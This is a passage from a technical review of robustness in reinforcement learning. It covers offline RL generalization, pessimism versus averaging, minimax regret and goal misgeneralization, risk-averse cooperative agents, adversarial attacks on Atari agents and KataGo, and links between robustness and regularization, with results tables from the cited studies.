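In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested offline agents in environments that were not used to collect the data. For each of the 16 Procgen games, they collected a million steps of play by an expert PPO agent on 200 levels, used 50 more levels to choose settings, and tested on 100 new ones. The methods included behavioural cloning, CQL, IQL, two transformers that learn from sequences of recorded play, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions that are likely under a model of the dataset.

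Behavioural cloning did best on the new levels, ahead of every method that estimates values. This might be unsurprising with expert data, where copying is a good strategy. So Mediratta and colleagues also built datasets in which half the play came from the expert and half from an earlier version that scored half as well. Cloning still did better than the value-estimating methods on this mixed data, even though value estimates should help an agent tell good actions from bad ones.

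To check their implementations, the researchers trained and tested the same methods on a single level. The methods did well there, and with mixed data the conservative ones matched or beat cloning on most games, as in earlier research. The disadvantage relative to cloning appeared only when the data came from many levels.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline reinforcement learning generalizes worse because it is risk-averse, avoiding actions it did not see in training and so falling back on poor behaviour in unfamiliar states. Their results give only weak support for this. Cloning also beat the other methods on the 200 training levels, where the states were much more familiar. With mixed data, scores fell by a similar amount on average for all methods between training levels and new levels. The conservative methods mostly scored lower on new levels because they had learned the training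 levels less well (underfitting), which Mediratta and colleagues note is common in this kind of benchmark. Nothing in cloning makes it more likely than CQL to choose actions that are missing from the data. The experiment also did not test CQL without its penalty, so it compares estimating values with copying and cannot isolate the effect of pessimism.

All the offline methods did worse than PPO agents that had learned by playing. However, the PPO agents had trained for 25 million steps, while each dataset contained one million, and their own actions had determined which states they explored.

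With the dataset fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 clearly improved scores on new levels for every method tested, while scores on training levels barely changed. Raising the number of steps from one million to ten million on the same 200 levels helped only slightly. In the first comparison, though, the PPO agents that supplied the data had also trained on more levels. Their play may have been easier to generalize from, so part of the gain could come from better demonstrations rather than more varied data.

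The other benchmark was WebShop, a simulated shopping site with more than a million products, where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a written instruction. Mediratta and colleagues trained cloning, CQL and BCQ on human demonstrations for 398 instructions and tested them on 500 new ones. They left out IQL because the set of available actions changes from page to page. Cloning had the highest average score on both the training and the new instructions. BCQ bought exactly the right item slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions, perhaps because it clicked "buy" only when an item was a strong match, but cloning did so more often on the new ones. Longer training raised scores on the training instructions and lowered them on the new ones, so overfitting was a problem here too.

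### The amount of pessimism and its pattern

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that how well conservative agents generalize depends on whether they are equally pessimistic about equivalent situations, not on how pessimistic they are. They therefore dispute the view that milder pessimism should help agents that generalize badly.

In the test task, a simulated two-jointed arm has its shoulder somewhere on a circle and must reach the centre with its hand. Rotating the whole scene changes what the agent observes but not which joint movements are best. A dataset can hide this symmetry by covering most movements when the shoulder is at the top of the circle but only a few when it is on the right. A conservative method will then penalize the same movement differently in the two places.

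The first theorem concerns a network that learns to reproduce pessimistic values. If those values are the same in equivalent training situations, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a sufficient margin, the network will very probably choose the best action in new situations too. This holds however far the values lie below the true ones. Intuitively, the policy depends only on which action ranks highest, and subtracting 1,000 from every value leaves the ranking unchanged. The second theorem shows that in some problems, mildly pessimistic values that differ between equivalent training situations guarantee poor performance in new situations, while far more pessimistic values that are the same in equivalent situations guarantee the best performance. Both theorems assume an infinitely wide network and a policy that is already optimal in training.

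Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the arm task, with the shoulder at four positions 90° apart, and tested them at other positions. The level of pessimism is the largest amount by which any estimated value falls below the true value, and the highest possible return is about 1.

| Level of pessimism | Symmetric: training return | Symmetric: test return | Asymmetric: training return | Asymmetric: test return |
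|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The largest difference in test return, 0.99 with symmetric values against 0.23 with asymmetric ones at a pessimism level of 10, overstates the effect on generalization, because the asymmetric values also halved the training return. The fairest comparison is at a level of 1, where both networks were perfect in training but scored 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.68 with asymmetric ones in the test. Greater symmetric pessimism improved the test return, perhaps because it widened the best action's lead. However, the asymmetric values followed a systematically wrong rule, and the gaps in a real dataset may be less misleading.

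In these tests the networks copied values that the researchers supplied. A further experiment used full offline learning with IQL, on data from a single shoulder position. Some agents also trained on copies of the data rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°, a technique called data augmentation. Others had an extra loss that penalized the policy network for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy. These are the test returns:

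| Dataset | IQL alone | With rotated copies | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

CQL gave similar results. The experiment did not vary the amount of pessimism. The gains came from extra variety and regularization. Both required the designers to know the symmetry in advance, which they often would not in a more complicated task.

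Weltevrede and colleagues call their setting in-distribution because the training and test positions come from the same distribution. With training data from four positions around the circle, handling a new position is interpolation. If all the data come from one position, a new position is an unmodelled shift, which the rotated copies turn into interpolation.

### Learning without penalties

Researchers have recently questioned whether offline learning needs deliberate pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) begins with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The dataset shows that the first pays out half the time and contains nothing about the second. A conservative agent with a large enough penalty always pulls the first arm, earning about 50 over 100 pulls. An agent that averages over what the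 second arm might pay will try it briefly and then keep the better one. This agent earns about 47 if the second arm pays 20% of the time and it gives up on that arm after ten pulls. It can earn about 80 if the second arm pays 80% of the time. Conservatism would be easier to justify if one pull of the second arm could break the machine.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the same idea to simulated robots. It fits 100 models of the environment to the data, draws one at random for each imagined episode, and trains a policy with memory to maximize the average return. This amounts to domain randomization over learned models, where disagreement among the models, rather than a designer, determines the range of variation.

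NEUBAY uses long imagined episodes, rather than a penalty, to limit the effect of inflated estimates. After H imagined steps, the target is the sum of the discounted imagined rewards plus γ^H times the Q-value of the state reached. If γ = 0.99, that Q-value has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.08 after 256, so overestimating it distorts the target much less. An imagined episode stops early if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Stricter limits on disagreement shortened the episodes, and the strictest limit lowered the average score on D4RL's twelve walking datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

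Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for disagreement between the models and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This comes close to the comparison that most offline studies lack, between pessimism and an average over the same set of environments. The average scores were as follows:

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
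| NeoRL walking (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a small penalty made no difference on the D4RL walking datasets and lowered scores elsewhere, and a large penalty lowered scores on every benchmark. But a penalty helped a lot on some individual datasets. On data from a medium-quality hopper policy, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version. They tuned them by checking scores in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a true offline learner.

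NEUBAY had the best average score of any algorithm tested on 7 of 33 datasets, but on all four benchmarks its overall average was lower than that of the best conservative method. It scored 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL walking and 28.8 against 64.9 across all six maze datasets. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Pessimism thus seems most useful where the data are good but show only a few ways of acting. Ni and colleagues recommend bringing penalties back where safety matters most.

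Other researchers keep conservative methods but make them less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) compute CQL-style estimates from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. Their method reduces excessive pessimism, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, and outperformed single-step methods on D4RL. Like NEUBAY, it uses longer stretches of experience, but they are recorded rather than imagined.

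### How far these tests reach

Conservatism demonstrably fixes the overestimation of untried actions, and the benefit is greatest when the data are narrow. NEUBAY shows that it is not the only remedy. The case for conservatism in new environments is much weaker, partly because few studies have tested it there:

| Study | What changed between data and test | Level of shift | Did the study vary pessimism? |
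|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | nothing | none | approximately, with SAC as the control |
| Park and colleagues | nothing, though agents reached new states | none | no |
| Mediratta and colleagues | game levels or shopping instructions | interpolation | no |
| Weltevrede and colleagues, supplied values | position of the arm | interpolation | yes, in amount and pattern |
| Weltevrede and colleagues, IQL | position of the arm | unmodelled shift without rotated copies, interpolation with them | no |
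| Ni and colleagues | nothing | none | yes |

The shopping test counts as interpolation because Mediratta and colleagues did not hold out whole product categories. Unlike the simulator experiments with friction and mass, none of these studies changed the physics after collecting the data. A direct test would be to train CQL with and without its penalty on data from many floors, then put both agents on a floor more slippery than any in the dataset. The penalty might help by keeping the hopper to strides that had worked on many floors, or hurt by ruling out the unusual stride that the new floor requires.

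## Shifts in goals, partners and opponents

An agent can fail in deployment even when the floor and its own motors behave as they did in training. It may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, or it may meet a partner with unfamiliar habits or an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. Researchers have tried worst-case training against all of these problems, and the results depend heavily on what the adversary could vary during training.

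### Worst return and worst regret

Most worst-case methods score a policy by its lowest return. An alternative is to score it by its highest regret, the shortfall from the best return attainable in the same environment. Training can differ greatly between the two objectives when some environments are harder than others.

Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with time. In an open maze, the quickest route earns 0.9. In a sealed maze, walls surround the cheese and every policy earns 0.

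| Policy | Return, open maze | Return, sealed maze | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanders at random | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three policies have the same lowest return, because the sealed maze fixes it at 0. Regret in the sealed maze is zero for every policy, so the highest regret depends on the open maze and ranks the policies correctly. An adversary trained to minimize return will also keep choosing the sealed maze, where the mouse never receives a reward and so learns nothing, whereas one trained to maximize regret will choose the open maze until the mouse can solve it.

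The same problem arises if the sealed maze is replaced with a long but solvable one where the best attainable return is 0.3. A policy that earns 0.3 in both mazes already has the highest possible minimum return, so the objective doesn't reward it for improving in the open maze, where it falls 0.6 short of the best attainable return.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and linked it to two older rules for decisions under ignorance, Abraham Wald's maximin principle and Leonard Savage's minimax regret. They also proved that, in tasks with a clear difference between success and failure, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. Neither maximin nor domain randomization guarantees this.

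Calculating regret requires the best attainable return, which is rarely known. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent in the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. It gets no reward for a sealed maze, since both agents get 0. Once the first agent has mastered the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones that the second agent can still solve. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than agents trained with domain randomization or a return-minimizing adversary.

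Regret is not always the better objective. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends maximizing the lowest return when performance must never fall below a certain level, as in surgery. Suppose the best attainable scores are 100 on an easy operation and 10 on a hard one. A careful surgical robot scores 50 and 10, and a fast one scores 100 and 5. The fast robot's highest regret is only 5, compared with 50 for the careful one. But if the patient dies when the score is below 8, the careful robot is the right choice.

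### Learning the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that its designer did not intend. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in a maze may learn to go to the top-left corner instead of to the cheese if the cheese is nearly always there during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

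Their first theorem concerns training for the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always takes the most efficient route to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at this policy, which will fail in deployment if most levels there are distinguishing. The theorem shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

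The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mixture of levels. Because the policy observes the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in each level, and hence in any mixture of levels. The theorem does not apply to the corner-seeking mouse, because an adversary can produce a large regret by moving the cheese.

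As with the robust Markov decision process, this guarantee applies only within a set, here the levels the adversary can choose. That set must include the levels that will occur in deployment, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The theorem also assumes that the adversary finds the levels with the highest regret, but if the adversary falls short, the bound worsens only in proportion to the shortfall.

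Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds:

| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using one key for each | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

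When keys are scarce, collecting every key is sensible. When there are ten keys and only three chests, it wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested every policy only on distinguishing levels. Domain randomization drew its training levels directly from the mixture. The regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 levels and favoured those with the highest estimated regret. One of them, ACCEL, also made altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could move a wall, for example, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

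Mice trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still moved competently, but towards the wrong objects. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL, when given the exact regret, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

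Domain randomization is the right control because it used the same mixture of levels, and the worst-case objective clearly helped beyond what varied levels did alone. It helped by changing the training data, since the regret-based methods usually replayed distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the mixture. A designer who already knew about the wrong goal could have achieved much the same result by raising the share of distinguishing levels to 10%, but the regret-based methods don't require anyone to identify the wrong goal in advance.

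The regret-based methods also ran extra episodes to evaluate levels, and took about twice as long to train. This doesn't seem to explain their advantage, because in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The thresholds of 10% and 1% depend on the setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input encoded each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

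When training included no distinguishing levels, the test was an unmodelled shift, and regret-based training also failed unless ACCEL's alterations could create such levels. When training included even a few, the test was interpolation with different level frequencies. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner that came closer to extrapolation, the cheese stayed within a small region around the corner during training but could be anywhere during testing. Regret-based training sometimes coped with this shift, so its protection could extend to cheese positions unavailable to the adversary.

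#### When regret is badly estimated

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from experience. It subtracted the mouse's current average return in a level from the highest return the mouse had achieved there. This works only if the mouse sometimes does well by luck, which is unlikely when there are few chests. Suppose the best attainable return in a level is 2.8, but the mouse has never earned more than 1.0 and now averages 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is 1.9. ACCEL is then likely to drop a level that could correct the mouse's behaviour, because the mouse appears to have mastered it.

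The exact calculation avoided this failure by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. Few practical tasks allow such an exhaustive check, so the results with exact regret show what the objective could achieve with a better estimator than current methods provide.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also made the same algorithms select levels with low returns instead of high regret. The resulting policies performed poorly even in ordinary levels, where the two goals agree. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary levels. The researchers suggest that the policies failed mainly because they almost never received a reward. They also proved that a policy with the best possible worst-case return can still pursue the wrong goal.

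### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn a shared task together can come to depend on each other's habits, such as free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. Suppose two players each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces a player's reward by 0.4. If one works and the other rests, the worker gets 0.6 and the other gets 1, and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. But if two players from different training runs are paired and both have learned to rest, both get 0.

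Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, address this by making each agent pessimistic about its partner. The objective is the penalized worst case described earlier, applied to the partner's behaviour:

*the minimum over q of { the agent's average return if its partner follows q + (1/τ) D(q‖the partner's actual policy) }.*

A larger τ means greater risk aversion. Suppose the partner works with probability 0.95. The certainty-equivalent formula gives resting a value of 0.92 at τ = 1 and 0.30 at τ = 10, and working a value of 0.6 in both cases, so the mildly risk-averse player rests and the strongly risk-averse one works. The adversary still cannot reweight an action with zero probability, but the method also rewards some randomness in behaviour, which keeps every action possible.

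Qu and colleagues proved that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions. If the level of risk aversion, τ, exceeds C/δ², the players' costs of effort differ by at most δ in every equilibrium. C depends on the game and on how much the method rewards randomness. Halving δ quadruples this threshold.

Pessimism can even improve performance with the original partner. In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target that requires a total force of 1. Each robot's loss is half the square of the shortfall plus half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each supplies a force of 1/3 and loses about 0.111, ignoring random variation. If both supplied 0.4, each would lose only 0.100, but neither would benefit from doing so alone. Moderate risk aversion raises the forces towards 0.4, because each robot prepares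 for the other to supply less. Too much risk aversion raises the forces further, and at 0.5 each robot loses 0.125.

In practice, a trained adversary replaces the partner and tries to lower the agent's return, but it is penalised for departing from the real partner's behaviour. This penalty rules out a saboteur with whom nobody could succeed, the equivalent of a sealed maze.

The main test was a kitchen on a 5×5 grid, where two agents carry onions to a pot. They share rewards for picking up onions (1) and delivering them (10), but each loses 0.2 for every move it makes. Qu and colleagues trained 30 agents with their risk-averse method and 30 with independent PPO, in which each agent maximizes its own average return. They then paired all 60 with one another. In every PPO training pair, one agent learned to free-ride and barely moved, and PPO agents often failed with new partners. The risk-averse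 agents shared the work, scored higher and did about as well with new partners as with their training partners.

In a game of tag where two agents chase a third, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones in training but better with unfamiliar partners. They also did better against an unfamiliar runner, even though the adversary had varied only their partners during training. In a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, risk-averse agents lost less performance with new partners than ordinary agents.

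A small experiment applied the method to language models that solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model answers alone, then sees both answers and revises its own, twice. In one test, the trained models worked with an untrained Llama model of 1 billion parameters. These are the trained models' own accuracies:

| Trained model | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 37.8% | 40.5% |
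| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 55.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Another test paired trained models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both answers were right. Risk-averse training raised this score in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points. The score is harder to interpret, since a pair could do well if the weaker model copied the stronger one. Risk-averse training did not change how well the models answered before seeing their partner's answers, so the gain came from how they handled those answers.

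These experiments did not include training with many different partners, the equivalent of domain randomization. Qu and colleagues argue that good populations of partners are hard to construct and require too many resources for large models, but without this comparison their results cannot show that pessimism works better than varied partners. They did test one form of regularization, a reward for more random behaviour, which earlier work had found helped agents cooperate with new partners in Hanabi. In the kitchen and in tag, changing the strength of that reward did not produce reliable cooperation.

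Villin and colleagues trained a varied population of partners, some more selfish or more averse to losses than others, and let an adversary choose how often the learner met each combination of them. In cooperative tasks, including a cooking game, this produced more robust learners than self-play or training on a uniform mixture of partners, including when they were tested with partners held back from training. The adversary could only reweight existing partners, so the worst-case guarantee covers only mixtures of them. *ROTATE* (2025) removes that restriction by training a generator to produce new teammates, and uses regret as the objective.

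### Natural changes to images

An adversary can also alter what an agent observes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested two methods that protect Atari-playing agents against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image. One, SA-DDQN, penalizes the network if any image within a small distance of the real one would make a different action look best. The other, RADIAL, calculates the range of values each action could have under such changes and penalizes overlaps between the ranges.

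Korkmaz then changed the picture in ways that neither method had prepared for, such as altering the brightness or contrast, rotating it slightly or adding compression artifacts. These changes lay outside the adversary's set, and over a wide range of settings adversarial training made agents less robust to them than ordinary training did. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value, an adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's was barely affected.

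The pattern has exceptions. When each change was applied at one fixed strength, almost every agent lost at least 88% of its score, so most of those results do not show which method is more robust. But when the image was blurred in the game BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost only 0.3% of its score, while the ordinary agent and the RADIAL agent each lost about 98%. Blur also did somewhat less damage to the adversarially trained agents in Pong.

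Korkmaz attributes the fragility to spatial frequency. The deliberately chosen changes mostly add fine detail to the image, while a change in brightness affects it broadly, so an agent trained to resist one may become more sensitive to the other. This could also explain the result with blur, which removes fine detail that SA-DDQN may have learned to ignore. But it doesn't explain why compression artifacts, which also affect fine detail, hurt SA-DDQN as much as they hurt an ordinarily trained agent. The comparison also leaves out agents trained on randomly altered images. Including them would show how much protection simple variety provides.

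### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In the board game Go, the opponent's possible actions are known exactly. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, yet researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting its tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against such attacks would remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already been starting some training games from positions typical of the ring attack, and by December 2023 the program no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They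 also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo was limited to 512 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman.

The developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with 65,536 search steps per move.

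They also tried a more systematic defence, alternating between training an attacker and training the program to resist it for nine rounds. The final program won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers. Attackers trained against the final program still succeeded:

| Attacker | Computation, relative to the defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
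| Trained further from the previous round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained separately from the nine rounds | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Trained separately from the nine rounds | under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

The last row shows some protection, since the undefended program lost 97% of games to the original attacker at 4,096 search steps. But both new attackers still used rings, with differences in shape that hardly matter to a human defender. The program had learned to resist particular versions of the attack but not how to defend against rings in general. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, did not remove the weakness.

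The Atari agents failed under changes outside the adversary's set. In Go, the set already contained every successful attack, since each consisted of legal moves that the training opponents could have played, but training had not found them. The hopper trained against a single opponent had a similar weakness against opponents from other training runs. A worst-case objective protects against the cases that training finds, which may be a small part of the set the designer had in mind.

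Finding more of those cases takes a lot of computation. Defending against any fixed attack took little, but in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to generate many different attacks, or training against a population of strategies instead of one attacker at a time.

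## Is it caution or regularization

Suppose a hopper trained on a worst-case objective stays upright on a floor that was not in its training, while a hopper trained with domain randomization falls. The first hopper's advantage could come from practice on hard cases, from regularization or from caution, and we would predict different results under each explanation.

If practice explains the gain, an agent that maximizes its average return should do just as well as the pessimistic agent once it trains on slippery floors as often. If regularization explains it, an equally strong penalty that targets no particular danger should work too. If caution explains it, the hopper should stride normally on floors like those in training and slow down on unfamiliar ones, even harmless ones.

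### Worst cases that amount to penalties

For some uncertainty sets, worst-case planning and regularization are the same calculation, as Derman, Geist and Mannor proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021). The core of the proof is short. In a given state, let π list the probabilities with which the policy takes each action, and let r list the estimated rewards. An adversary may add any list of changes d to the rewards, as long as its length ‖d‖, the square root of the sum of squares, is at most ρ. The changes alter the expected reward by π·d, the sum of each probability times the matching change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, π·d is never below −‖π‖‖d‖, and the adversary reaches this limit by pointing d in the opposite direction to π. Therefore

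*worst-case expected reward = π·r − ρ‖π‖.*

A penalty on the policy has replaced the adversary. The length ‖π‖ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 1/√n if it chooses evenly among n actions, so the penalty favours more random policies.

Suppose a long stride earns 2, a short one earns 1.5, and ρ = 1. Always taking the long stride has a worst-case reward of 1, because the adversary uses its whole budget on that stride. The best policy takes the long stride 69% of the time. The adversary then does the most damage by lowering the long stride's reward by 0.91 and the short one's by 0.41, which leaves both worth 1.09. Randomizing helps only because the two actions share one budget. If the adversary had a separate budget for each action, it would lower both rewards equally, and the long stride would remain the best choice.

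The same argument covers changes to the environment. Let the adversary change the probability of each next state after each action, with a total length of at most κ. The damage to expected future value is then at most γκ‖π‖‖V‖, where V lists the values of all states. The robust value becomes

*V(s) = the maximum over π of [ the ordinary expected value − ρ‖π‖ − γκ‖π‖‖V‖ ].*

The last term penalizes both the policy and the values, hence "twice regularized". Derman and colleagues showed that two familiar regularizers, a bonus for random behaviour and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, also each correspond to a worst case over rewards, although the set of possible rewards then depends on the policy.

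The equivalence holds for a narrow kind of uncertainty, in which the altered probabilities need not add up to 1. The adversary's best change removes probability from valuable states without adding it elsewhere. Derman and colleagues also needed κ to be small to guarantee that their planning method converges. With γ = 0.99 and 25 states, the limit is about 0.002, far too small to represent a floor of a different material. On a 5×5 grid world, the penalty and the explicit worst case gave the same values for a fixed policy, as the theorem requires. The calculation took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the explicit worst case. Derman and colleagues did not test whether the resulting policies perform well in a changed environment.

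The equivalence makes the regularization explanation hard to test. If a penalty is derived from the uncertainty set, the penalized objective and the worst-case objective are the same function, so no experiment can distinguish them. A useful comparison needs a generic penalty, such as a fixed bonus for randomness. The longer version of the work, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), cites only four earlier papers that connect robustness with regularization in reinforcement learning, although statisticians have long known of the connection in simpler problems.

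### Robustness from random behaviour

One generic penalty, used by maximum-entropy methods such as the SAC algorithm, is already standard in reinforcement learning. These methods maximize the return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are. They were designed to improve exploration and stability, but users noticed that the resulting policies also often withstood disturbances.

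Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gave a partial explanation. Suppose every reward r is positive and an episode lasts T steps. Replace the reward with

*(1/T) ln r + the entropy of the next state,*

and train with the entropy bonus. If the policy's total score is J, its return is at least T × exp(J) in every environment within a certain set around the training one. The set's size is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a guarantee over more environments.

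This theorem does not show that regularization alone produces robustness, because taking the logarithm of the reward already introduces risk aversion. An even gamble between rewards of 100 and 1 has a higher average than a certain reward of 20, but a lower average logarithm (2.3 against 3.0). Without the logarithm, the guarantee applies to a different reward from the one used in training. The result is also only a lower bound, and the set differs from the KL sets that robust methods usually use. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over KL sets. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that maximum-entropy learning can solve any worst-case problem over rewards given the right substitute reward, but finding that substitute requires solving the worst-case problem first.

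The experiments are better evidence for regularization, because most of them used generic entropy bonuses. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle was then placed on the usual route. A policy trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy, trained with the bonus, had learned many routes, some of which were still clear. In another experiment, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most damaging hole position. When the hole could move only slightly, both policies nearly always succeeded. When it could move 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and neither handled larger shifts.

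Eysenbach and Levine also compared the entropy bonus with two methods that train against an opponent, on tasks where the robot's mass changed after training. With a large bonus, maximum-entropy learning did at least as well as both. This result on an unmodelled shift is what the regularization explanation predicts. But the methods also differed in their learning algorithms, which could explain some of the result. A cleaner comparison used policies that differed only in the size of the bonus, and moved the puck partway through an episode. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest bonus withstood large displacements.

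The robot sometimes avoids the obstacle because it keeps choosing at random among the routes it learned, and some of them happen to be clear. None of this behaviour is caution, because the robot doesn't change its route in response to the obstacle. If four of ten equally likely routes are blocked, it will fail 40% of the time, however unfamiliar the scene is. The policy does act less randomly near low-reward regions than elsewhere, but it learned where those regions were during training.

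### Worst-group training and regularization

Experiments on classification separate practice from regularization more clearly than most work on agents. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on data with misleading patterns. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The other datasets were CelebA, where blond hair is rare among the men, and MultiNLI, where sentence pairs containing words such as "never" often contradict each other.

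Their method, group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently does worst. After each batch, it raises the weight of groups with high losses. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the test data, in per cent:

| Dataset | Regularization | Average objective | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
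| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty on large weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

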